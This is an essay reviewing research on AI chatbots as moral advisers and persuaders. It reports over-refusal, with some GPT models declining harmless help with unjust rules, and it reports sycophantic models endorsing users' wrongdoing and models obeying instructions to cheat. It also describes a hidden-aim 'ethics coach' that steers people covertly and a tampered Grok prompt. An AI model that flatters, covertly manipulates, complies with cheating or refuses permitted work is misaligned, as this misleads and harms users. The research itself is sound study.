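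Participants in the lottery study had also told the researchers how much they meant to give before they talked to anyone, and may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. They knew they were talking to an AI, while participants in the canvassing study did not. To separate these explanations, researchers could give two groups the same model, the same charity and the same sum of money, and vary only the AI's instructions, telling it to persuade one group and advise the other.

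How an AI asks for money seems to matter less than whether it asks. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked with one of eight chatbots that asked for donations to a wildlife charity. The chatbots were either optimistic or pessimistic, and varied in how authoritative and emotional they were. The chatbot's overall personality did not change how people divided a virtual €10 between that charity and one they preferred. People tended to donate more when the chatbot was pessimistic, even though they trusted it less. In the petition experiments, all eight strategies worked, and the best produced only about 7.5 points more than the worst.

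This is a problem for designs that leave the decision to the user, such as Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser and Lara's Socratic assistant, because an adviser without an aim may not change what the user does. Giving the AI an aim can change conduct, at least briefly, but someone has to choose that aim.

An adviser that openly argued for its own view would fall between the two. In the lottery study, it would have told people it would give the whole £97 itself, then helped them decide. ChatGPT did nothing close to this in that study, so its failure isn't evidence against a franker adviser. A Socratic assistant would also ask harder questions than ChatGPT did. We don't yet know whether people would act on the answers or just end the conversation.

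### What repeated use might add

A person may talk with the same assistant every day for years, and experiments on a single conversation cannot measure the effect of that repetition, which could be large. Suppose someone has one openly persuasive conversation a month, each conversation adds 13 points to their agreement with some moral view, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives from each month to the next. The effect would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. The peak would be less than twice that of a single conversation, but the effect would not disappear. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful if the arguments are the same.

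The best test so far is discouraging. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and paid American voters to use it at least ten times a week. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of quiet persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation changed them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, that would be a difference of about one percentage point for the quiet persuasion and 21 for the single conversation.

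The main reason is that basic income hardly ever came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Low exposure wasn't the only problem, since people whose habits gave the assistant more than twice as many chances to bring it up were no more persuaded than the rest, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

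A passing remark about basic income is very different from a discussion someone has chosen to have, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who return every week to work on their temper or honesty. It is more relevant to whether a general-purpose assistant could improve people who never ask for moral advice. A would-be attacker who uses an assistant for code and letters would be in much the same position as these voters. Few conversations with assistants are mainly about ethics, so an assistant that gave moral advice only when the subject came up naturally might rarely give any.

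The assistant changed opinions more when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss a particular subject. A conversation in which it presented social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a moral adviser would have to get its users to set aside time for the subject, as a language course or a therapist does.

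Few studies have looked at repeated conversations that people choose to have with AI. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed climate change, health misinformation or fear of mathematics with an AI once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants said how they would divide an imaginary €100 with a charity. Everyone talked to the AI, so the study has no control group, and participants lost nothing by giving away imaginary money. The data could still help show whether the fourth conversation influences people as much as the first.

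Repetition may matter more for habits than for opinions, as it seems to have in Liberia. Planning when and how to act was one of the better strategies for winning signatures. An assistant could help someone make such a plan and ask a few days later whether they had kept to it, but none of these experiments tried that.

### Acts with a higher price

The people in these experiments gave a signature, a few pence or part of a lottery ticket, and none of them risked a job, a friendship or a prison sentence. The only evidence about more serious decisions is self-reported. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that 60% of participants in the British trial said they had followed the AI's advice even on severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. As with the 75%, some of them would have done the same thing anyway.

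A method that gets people to sign a petition may not stop a technician from releasing a virus or persuade an officer to disobey. A small push is enough only for people who are already nearly willing to act, and there are far fewer of them when the act is difficult or risky. If 20% of people are nearly willing to sign a petition and 0.1% are nearly willing to resign in protest, an equally persuasive conversation would produce 200 times as many signatures as resignations.

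Researchers could test acts in between. A hospital or a university could offer a random half of its laboratory staff regular conversations with an AI about how to raise safety concerns, and count how many problems each half reported over the following two years. Reporting a colleague's mistake takes some courage, happens often enough to measure, and could prevent an accident in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

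## Whether AI gives good moral advice and what it does to its users

If laboratory staff followed an AI adviser's suggestions, the effect on safety would depend on what it suggested. An adviser that persuaded a technician to trust the head of the laboratory and keep quiet about a leak would make an accident more likely. In tests of moral reasoning, the best language models do fairly well. Assistants do worse when they advise people who have behaved badly and want to be told they did nothing wrong.

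### How people rate the advice

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, and several teams have compared AI advice with his. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and GPT-4o did better than Appiah on almost every measure.

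GPT-4o may have seen some of those columns during its training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 twenty dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model's release. They also included one of Appiah's replies so that GPT-4 could copy his style. Members of the public, business students and 17 experts (academics and clergy) rated the answers without knowing who had written them. These raters found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, but when they saw both answers to a dilemma, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among the public, at almost 60%, while the experts' 55% and the students' 51% could be due to chance.

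Useful advice can still be wrong, and readers can't easily separate what an answer recommends from how well it is written. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't separate the two either. Style may also explain an earlier result. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of human writers. But the human writers were undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that the model seemed morally superior because of its language.

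People don't seem to need reasons to accept moral advice. *Justification optional* describes an experiment in which 1,269 people accepted advice as readily without a justification as with one, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human. Distrust of AI offers little protection against its bad advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

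Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah attributes the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" that it found through its broad training. Advice close to that average will seem sensible to most raters, because their own views are close to it too. Such advice is probably good enough for deciding whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair. But in 1800, average opinion in much of the world accepted slavery, and an adviser that defended it would have received good ratings. If Persson and Savulescu are right that ordinary moral feeling barely responds to the number of victims or to future generations, the average is likely to be wrong about catastrophic risk.

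### Tests of the reasoning

Most tests that don't use ratings have a similar weakness. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared cases. Such a test can't show whether a model had a good reason for its answer, and a model loses marks if it is right where people are wrong.

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested how well models handle the intermediate steps of moral reasoning. They expect an artificial moral adviser to start from an abstract value such as honesty, work out what it requires in the situation, and then check the likely consequences of each possible action against that requirement. For the biologist with the dangerous method, honesty might require telling the journal about the risk, but it wouldn't settle whether to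 publish. Performance varied considerably between models. They had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible interpretation when the premises don't determine one. The benchmark covered only open models, which anyone can download, so it provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed what a good analysis should consider. When models wrote free-form essays on the dilemmas, even the best covered only about 70% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists rather than essays, so they had models write checklists for 100 of the cases. The results are below. The percentages give more weight to more important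 points.

| Model | Points covered in a free analysis | Points covered in a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 86% |

Some of the philosophers' checklists also made the models look worse than they were. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the checklists broke the benchmark's own rule that items should be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

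But the last two rows of the table are a reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are small, old models that few people would trust with a hard decision, yet they listed considerations almost as well as the best models, so this seems to be the easy part. A free analysis is closer to what a user needs, because it has to select the points that matter and reach a conclusion. On that task, the three large models scored about 15 points higher than the small ones. The newer large models were not clearly better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is the oldest of the three and scored highest. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a reasonable answer is a different ability from knowing them.

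### When irrelevant details change the verdict

A good adviser should give the same advice when nothing relevant has changed. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, irrelevant passages, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral choices. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In hard dilemmas, the passages shifted the probability of choosing a given action by between 10 and 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even in easy choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver, unpleasant passages made the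 Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose the right action. Most of that drop came from adding any text at all, since unpleasant passages did at most 9 points worse than neutral ones. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, which is not how people normally use an assistant.

Newer models do better on a related test. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes giving models 1,000 cases with and without distractions, including unrelated chat transcripts. The models picked out largely the same morally relevant facts either way, although the distractions completely disrupted a very small model's answers. This doesn't contradict Shaw and colleagues, because a model could notice the same facts and still reach a different verdict.

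Lazar's team also tested whether models' values are coherent. They wrote seven versions of a statement, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last, and compared every version with the same alternatives. For example, a model that prefers saving 100 people to some alternative half the time should prefer saving 1,000 people to it at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model not yet trained to be an assistant. They were less coherent on subjects further from that training. Few training conversations are likely to resemble a decision about reporting a colleague's secret virus, so good advice on everyday dilemmas is only moderate evidence that a model would give good advice on that decision.

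Users may not notice when an AI's moral advice is inconsistent. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. They also reported that people's judgements tended to follow whichever advice they read.

### A preference for leaving things as they are

Some of the errors have a consistent direction. In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

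All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so they could answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I stay silent?" PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas. Cheung, Maier and Lieder traced them to the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so different training might remove them.

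A bias towards inaction could help prevent catastrophes that somebody has to start, because it would discourage launching a first strike or publishing instructions for making a virus. It would do harm where the danger comes from people letting things continue, as with climate change or a laboratory where nobody reports the leaks.

Advice on climate policy shows the same tendency. University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts. When asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the trade-offs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the framing. A model might therefore advise a government to keep an existing carbon tax but advise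 a neighbouring government against introducing one.

So the models' bias works against most of what would reduce emissions because it is new, not because it is climate action. The bias was clearest for policy, and ScholarPeer reports no clear bias in advice on recipes or home heating. Seth Wynes, who worked on the study, suggests asking the model to make the case for doing something new. Users can do this easily, but only if they know about the bias.

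Models can also defer too much to rules. Lazar's team asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would hurt nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as they did when refusal was justified. xAI's Grok helped with nearly everything, including many clearly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between good and bad rules. An officer with doubts about an unlawful order needs an adviser that can make this distinction, although the team has not yet tested cases that serious.

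### Telling users they are right

In most of these tests, nobody present had a stake in the case the model judged, but real users often do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful plans that users described, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

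Comparing AI with strangers on a forum may exaggerate the problem, because strangers have no friendship to protect. Someone who would otherwise have complained to a loyal friend might have heard much the same from that friend as from the AI.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Some talked with a model that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and others with one that disagreed more readily. After eight turns, people who had talked with the agreeable model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, that willingness was 28% and 21% lower.

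Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI changed these results. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of the same study found that the agreeable model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may have given users less reason to apologise.

Everyone in these experiments received advice, so the experiments can't show whether the agreeable model left people worse off than if they had talked to no one. The franker model may have caused some of the gap by making people more conciliatory. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, and saying that one is willing to apologise is easier than apologising.

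A technician who one day wants revenge through mass murder may start with a grievance against a supervisor. If an assistant agrees every night that the supervisor is to blame, it could make a reconciliation less likely. Nobody has tested this. Commercial assistants refuse to help with murder, and for most users the worst result of such agreement would be a lost friendship. An agreeable assistant poses a different problem for a head of government, because subordinates often flatter leaders already and the assistant would be one more adviser that never objects.

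### Help with cheating

People also ask AI systems to act for them, which makes some kinds of wrongdoing easier. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. In another version, they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting it a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them gain from false reports without lying themselves or telling the machine to lie. Only 12% to 16% then chose full honesty.

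The team also had people write instructions for either a human or a language model. Most of the human agents refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, while models such as GPT-4o usually obeyed. Adding a specific ban on misreporting to the instructions reduced the models' cheating more than a general appeal to ethics did, but usually didn't stop it.

These were minor lies told for small sums, and newer models may refuse more often. But the result also matters for large crimes, which have usually needed many helpers, some of whom refuse. Aum Shinrikyo could not have attacked five trains without followers willing to carry the sarin. An AI agent that followed harmful instructions more readily than people do would remove the need to find willing helpers, even if it never changed anybody's values.

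Advice can also encourage dishonesty. Margarita Leib and colleagues gave people advice written by either a person or an early language model before a similar die-rolling task. Advice to cheat increased cheating, but advice to be honest had no effect. The results were the same for human and AI advice, even when people knew which they were reading. Advice to cheat gave them an excuse to earn more, while following advice to be honest meant giving up money.

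This asymmetry probably isn't general, though if it were, an AI moral adviser could make people worse much more easily than better. The advice in Leib's experiment was a short text that participants couldn't question, whereas the AI that competed with professional canvassers got people to give up money by explaining in a conversation what a donation would achieve.

### Why flattery pays

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeable model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is another reason to doubt ratings of moral advice, since an adviser can get a higher rating by telling people they were right.

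Developers also use ratings to train models. They commonly have people compare possible replies, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If people prefer to hear that they behaved well, the model will learn to tell them so, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Competition adds to the pressure to flatter users. Suppose a frank assistant keeps 85% of its users each month and a flattering one keeps 90%. After a year, the frank assistant has 14% of its original users and the flattering one has 28%. A company that looked only at these figures would conclude that flattery served its users better.

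But too much flattery can put users off. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early tests with users had looked good, but the new version praised almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew it within days after widespread complaints. Businesses also lose money if an assistant agrees with their mistakes. These pressures work best against flattery that people can recognise. Someone who is told they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never find out that the advice was bad.

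Sycophancy has persisted in models newer than those Cheng and colleagues tested. In the lottery study on charitable giving, ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed most users' plans. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (November 2026) reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models could quickly abandon established facts about the climate when users objected. A model that gives up well-supported facts so easily is unlikely to defend an unwelcome moral judgement for long.

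### Which way assistants push people now

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a study of group discussions. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 students discuss whether a self-driving car should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some groups had three students. In others, the third member was secretly GPT-5, playing either a supportive teammate who looked for consensus or a sceptic who questioned everyone.

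Students with the supportive teammate gave reasons for their claims and acknowledged exceptions more often than students in all-human groups. The sceptic modestly broadened the range of moral concerns that came up. Neither changed many final decisions, which depended mainly on what the students had thought at the start. None of the students had done anything wrong or stood to lose anything by changing their minds, so the task was easier than admitting fault in a quarrel.

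The supportive teammate helped most with the quality of arguments, which is encouraging because it suggests that an assistant doesn't have to be harsh. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the same, since people's willingness to apologise depended on whether the AI endorsed their conduct, not on how warmly it spoke. An assistant could comfort someone after a quarrel and still ask how the other person saw it.

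On present evidence, AI assistants probably make their users' moral conduct slightly worse by default. The benefits are mostly better arguments that don't change decisions, while the harms include making users less willing to make amends and making it easier to cheat. These harms are uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice, and the cheating experiments involved small stakes. Even advice that people follow may do them little good. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most participants said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but two or three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with it.

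The effect on catastrophic risk is harder to judge, and it may raise some risks while lowering others. It probably worsens the risk from climate change, because assistants may give millions of people, including some officials, a slightly stronger case for keeping things as they are. For deliberate attacks, assistants' refusals and bias towards inaction may outweigh any encouragement they give to grievances, at least while would-be attackers use models with these limits.

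Much of the everyday harm looks avoidable. Developers could get an assistant to raise the other person's point of view without settling which moral theory is correct, and a user who was in the right could still say so. The obstacle is commercial, because a company that made its assistant franker might lose users to one that didn't.

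## When moral influence becomes manipulation

A company could try to make millions of people kinder by training its assistant to raise the other person's side of every quarrel, and most of them would never know. Some would call this good advice and others manipulation. The disagreement matters in practice because the same hidden method might also make people crueller.

### What makes influence manipulative

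Philosophers generally place manipulation somewhere between honest persuasion and force, but they disagree about what distinguishes it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. In this account, a manipulator deliberately exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, in a way the person doesn't and couldn't easily notice. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it openly helps people think. Placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria is probably manipulative, because it relies on a bias that customers are unaware of, but Susser and colleagues add that it may still be justified.

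Some manipulation is obvious, which is a problem for this definition. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Another account therefore defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people fear. But chatbots influence people through words they read and think about, so this definition would cover hardly anything chatbots do. Expanding it to include every appeal that isn't strictly rational would cover too much, such as dressing smartly for an interview.

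In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His account covers nagging and guilt trips as well as lies.

Suppose a laboratory technician suspects that a colleague has concealed a leak and asks an AI system whether to report it. An open Socratic assistant asks what the technician saw, who could fall ill, and whether they would report a stranger for the same thing. This is not manipulation under any of these accounts, because the technician can see what the assistant is doing and may answer that the evidence is too weak. But if the assistant always asked about possible victims and never about the harm of a false accusation, it would be covertly steering the technician, even though each question was fair.

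Now suppose the laboratory's owner has secretly instructed an adviser to discourage reports. This is hidden influence, at least if the adviser exploits some weakness, such as the technician's fear of losing their job. The adviser may not bypass the technician's reason, because they could use only true and relevant points, such as the colleague's good safety record. A charity that secretly instructed the adviser to encourage reports would be manipulating the technician in the same way, though its better aim might justify this.

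A general assistant trained to nudge everyone towards kindness is harder to classify. It might mention the strangers at risk whenever a user faces a choice like the technician's. If the company announces this policy, the assistant is openly giving people a relevant reason; otherwise, users see each reminder but not the policy behind it. And if training rewards whatever makes users behave more kindly, the model may learn to exploit guilt or loneliness without anyone at the company choosing those methods.

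Many definitions of manipulation require intent, which a model may not have. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues instead that manipulators are careless, in that they want to influence someone but don't care whether their method shows the person a good reason. By this standard, a company manipulates its users if it rewards a model for making them kinder and never checks how the model does it. A company is careless in the same way if it trains a model to please users and the model learns to flatter them. This is probably the most useful account for AI, because developers can use it to decide what to check without settling whether a model has intentions.

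Even if an assistant can't avoid some influence, because it has to phrase its answers somehow, that doesn't justify every kind of influence a developer might choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival misses the interview.

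Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Tricking a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location would be justified if nothing more honest worked. Since moral enhancement is supposed to prevent catastrophes, its advocates could make the same argument for manipulating everybody.

### The argument for secrecy

Crutchfield (2019) makes an argument of this kind in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*. Crutchfield assumes that moral bioenhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent Ultimate Harm, and asks how a government should carry out a compulsory programme. In an open programme, doctors would give children the enhancement much as they give vaccines. In a secret one, they would give it along with the vaccines, without the children or their parents knowing.

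Crutchfield thinks the secret programme is better for four reasons. Fewer people would avoid the enhancement, so the programme would be more likely to prevent a catastrophe. Nobody would have to fine or imprison people who refused. Everyone would receive the same treatment, whereas under an open programme the rich could pay the fines and avoid enhancement. And nobody would suffer from knowing that the state had changed them against their will. Crutchfield concedes that an open programme is better for transparency and solidarity, and perhaps for trust, but gives these values less weight.

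Crutchfield also argues that secrecy protects autonomy, because people who know that someone else gave them their compassion will find it hard to regard it as their own, while people who don't know will embrace it. This is the weakest part of the argument. Regarding compassion as your own doesn't make it so, just as a forged painting doesn't become authentic when people can't detect the forgery.

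Crutchfield argues only that if moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. Crutchfield accepts that a reader who finds the secret programme intolerable can use the same argument to reject compulsion. That is the more natural conclusion for anyone who values consent.

Alexander Zambrano objects that the secret programme does not meet the conditions for restricting liberty in the name of public health, and that it damages autonomy more than an open one would. Crutchfield rejects both objections in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Zambrano thinks people who knew of the enhancement could reject their new values, and Crutchfield replies that the programme would then fail.

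In *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, Austin-Eames (2023) doubts that knowledge would give people this power. Someone who learned that others had planted their wish to help their family would probably still want to help. But an open programme would let people refuse beforehand and accept the penalty.

Austin-Eames also objects that nobody knows how much secrecy would reduce the risk. In the summer of 2021, about 3% of people in the UK refused a Covid-19 vaccine. Disguising it as a flu vaccine might have got them vaccinated too, but Austin-Eames thinks the small gain would not have justified the deception. The comparison probably understates the benefit of secrecy for moral enhancement, because the 3% who refused enhancement would not be a random sample. If they included half of all would-be mass killers, an open programme would miss half of the danger.

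But a secret programme could fail badly if people discovered it. If 1,000 people had to know about it, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of it coming out that year would be about 63%. Austin-Eames expects that discovery would make people suspect other programmes, including ordinary vaccination, and could lead to riots. Crutchfield suggests that the administrators might keep the secret better if they were morally enhanced too, but more honest administrators might be quicker to reveal it.

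A secret programme of AI persuasion would be easier to start than one that used the water supply, because one software update can reach every user. But it would lose much of the advantage that Crutchfield claims for secrecy. People can switch to another company's model, or stop using AI, more easily than they can avoid the water supply. Outside researchers also test popular models constantly and could notice a change in the advice.

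### A chatbot that pushed in both directions

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot adviser with a hidden aim. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work, and in another, a judge takes a case in which a friend is the defendant. After rating each event, participants talked with the chatbot for five minutes. Four of the conversations were about the event and four about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

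The chatbot that discussed the events had instructions to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" while pushing the person's rating in a particular direction. If someone had rated an event below 5, it asked questions that drew attention to things like irreversible harm. If they had rated it above 5, it brought up the pressures on the wrongdoer or ways to put things right. It never revealed which way it was pushing, and to the user it would have looked much like a Socratic assistant.

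The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions and who completed the follow-up.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter judgement | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient judgement | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral chat | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Participants rated the chatbot with the hidden aim as no more convincing than the neutral one, and liked both about equally. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. These ratings are weak evidence of that, because a chatbot that talks about cats and dogs has little to convince anyone of. Asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

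The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the changes. The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by comparing the discussed events with undiscussed ones that had similar starting ratings. Just after the conversations, only the ratings of the discussed events had moved, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up two weeks later, however, the high ratings of undiscussed events had fallen too, so the chatbot may have caused only part of the leniency that remained.

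Thinking about an event for five minutes might also have made people's judgements more moderate without any persuasion, and the neutral chats gave people no chance to do that. A better experiment would choose the direction of persuasion at random, so that the chatbot sometimes urged people with strict views to become even stricter. It would also need a larger sample that wasn't mostly students.

Overall, the chatbot modestly shifted how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers just after the conversations, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. People who had become more lenient about an act did not clearly want a lighter punishment for it. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions were about immorality, not punishment. The result fits other evidence that AI systems mostly change what they are instructed to change, and it is a reason not to assume that these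 people would have acted differently.

Experiments on writing assistants have used larger samples. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey both leaned towards that side. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar effects in 2026 with more than 2,500 people and several political issues, including the death penalty. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the effect.

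These assistants supplied words without arguing with anyone, and people accepted some of the words and moved closer to the view they had just expressed. An officer who used such a tool to draft reports about civilian deaths might gradually come to see the deaths as less serious, but nobody has tested whether repeated use has that effect.

### Who chooses the direction

A single rule determined whether Teng and colleagues' chatbot encouraged strictness or leniency. The rest of its instructions, including those to be polite and neutral, stayed the same. A tool that can make people care more about strangers can probably also make them care less, so its effect on catastrophic risk depends on who controls it.

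Shifting people's morals in the wrong direction could do more harm than an equal shift in the right direction does good. In the earlier bell-curve example, lowering everyone's readiness to harm strangers by 0.2 standard deviations removed about 146,000 dangerous people. Raising it by 0.2 would add about 325,000, because more people are just below the threshold for being dangerous than just above it. If those were the only two possibilities, the tool would have to be about 69% likely to shift people in the right direction to avoid increasing the expected number of dangerous people.

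Someone planning an atrocity also needs to influence far fewer people than a moral adviser, which has to reach almost every potential attacker to prevent one. Aum Shinrikyo needed only a handful of willing followers, and a chatbot that kept repeating their leader's promises might have helped them overcome their doubts.

Developers have the most direct control over a model's answers. They choose its training and hidden instructions, and can change those instructions for every user within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most capable AI could decide contests of persuasion, so that a campaign with a weaker case but a stronger model might win. The company with the best model would have this advantage in every dispute that concerned it, including those about how governments should regulate AI.

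States can force developers to use that control. China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. A government preparing for war could require assistants to make enemy civilians seem less important. It could also block foreign models that didn't do this.

Intruders and disloyal employees can take control of a model. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the replies were so out of place. A change that made a model's replies slightly more forgiving of cruelty, and only when the subject came up, could go unnoticed for much longer.

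Anyone with a capable model can already tell it to persuade people, so abandoning moral advisers would not remove this danger. Building a moral adviser adds to the danger mainly if it gives a single organisation people's trust and detailed records of what changes their moral views. A company or government would also set a bad precedent if it got people used to secret moral guidance on the grounds that the guidance was good.

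### What the rules allow

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

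Because these bans require harm, an assistant secretly trained to make people kinder would probably be legal. A system that made people more tolerant of violence could break the law, but a regulator would have to connect it to significant harm, which is difficult if each conversation has only a small effect. The Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but people can know this without knowing what the AI is trained to achieve. It also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't protect people from some of the most dangerous uses by governments.

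The companies' own rules are stricter in some ways. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, rules out using them for terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should help users reach their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". It adds that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits OpenAI sets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a promise never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose.

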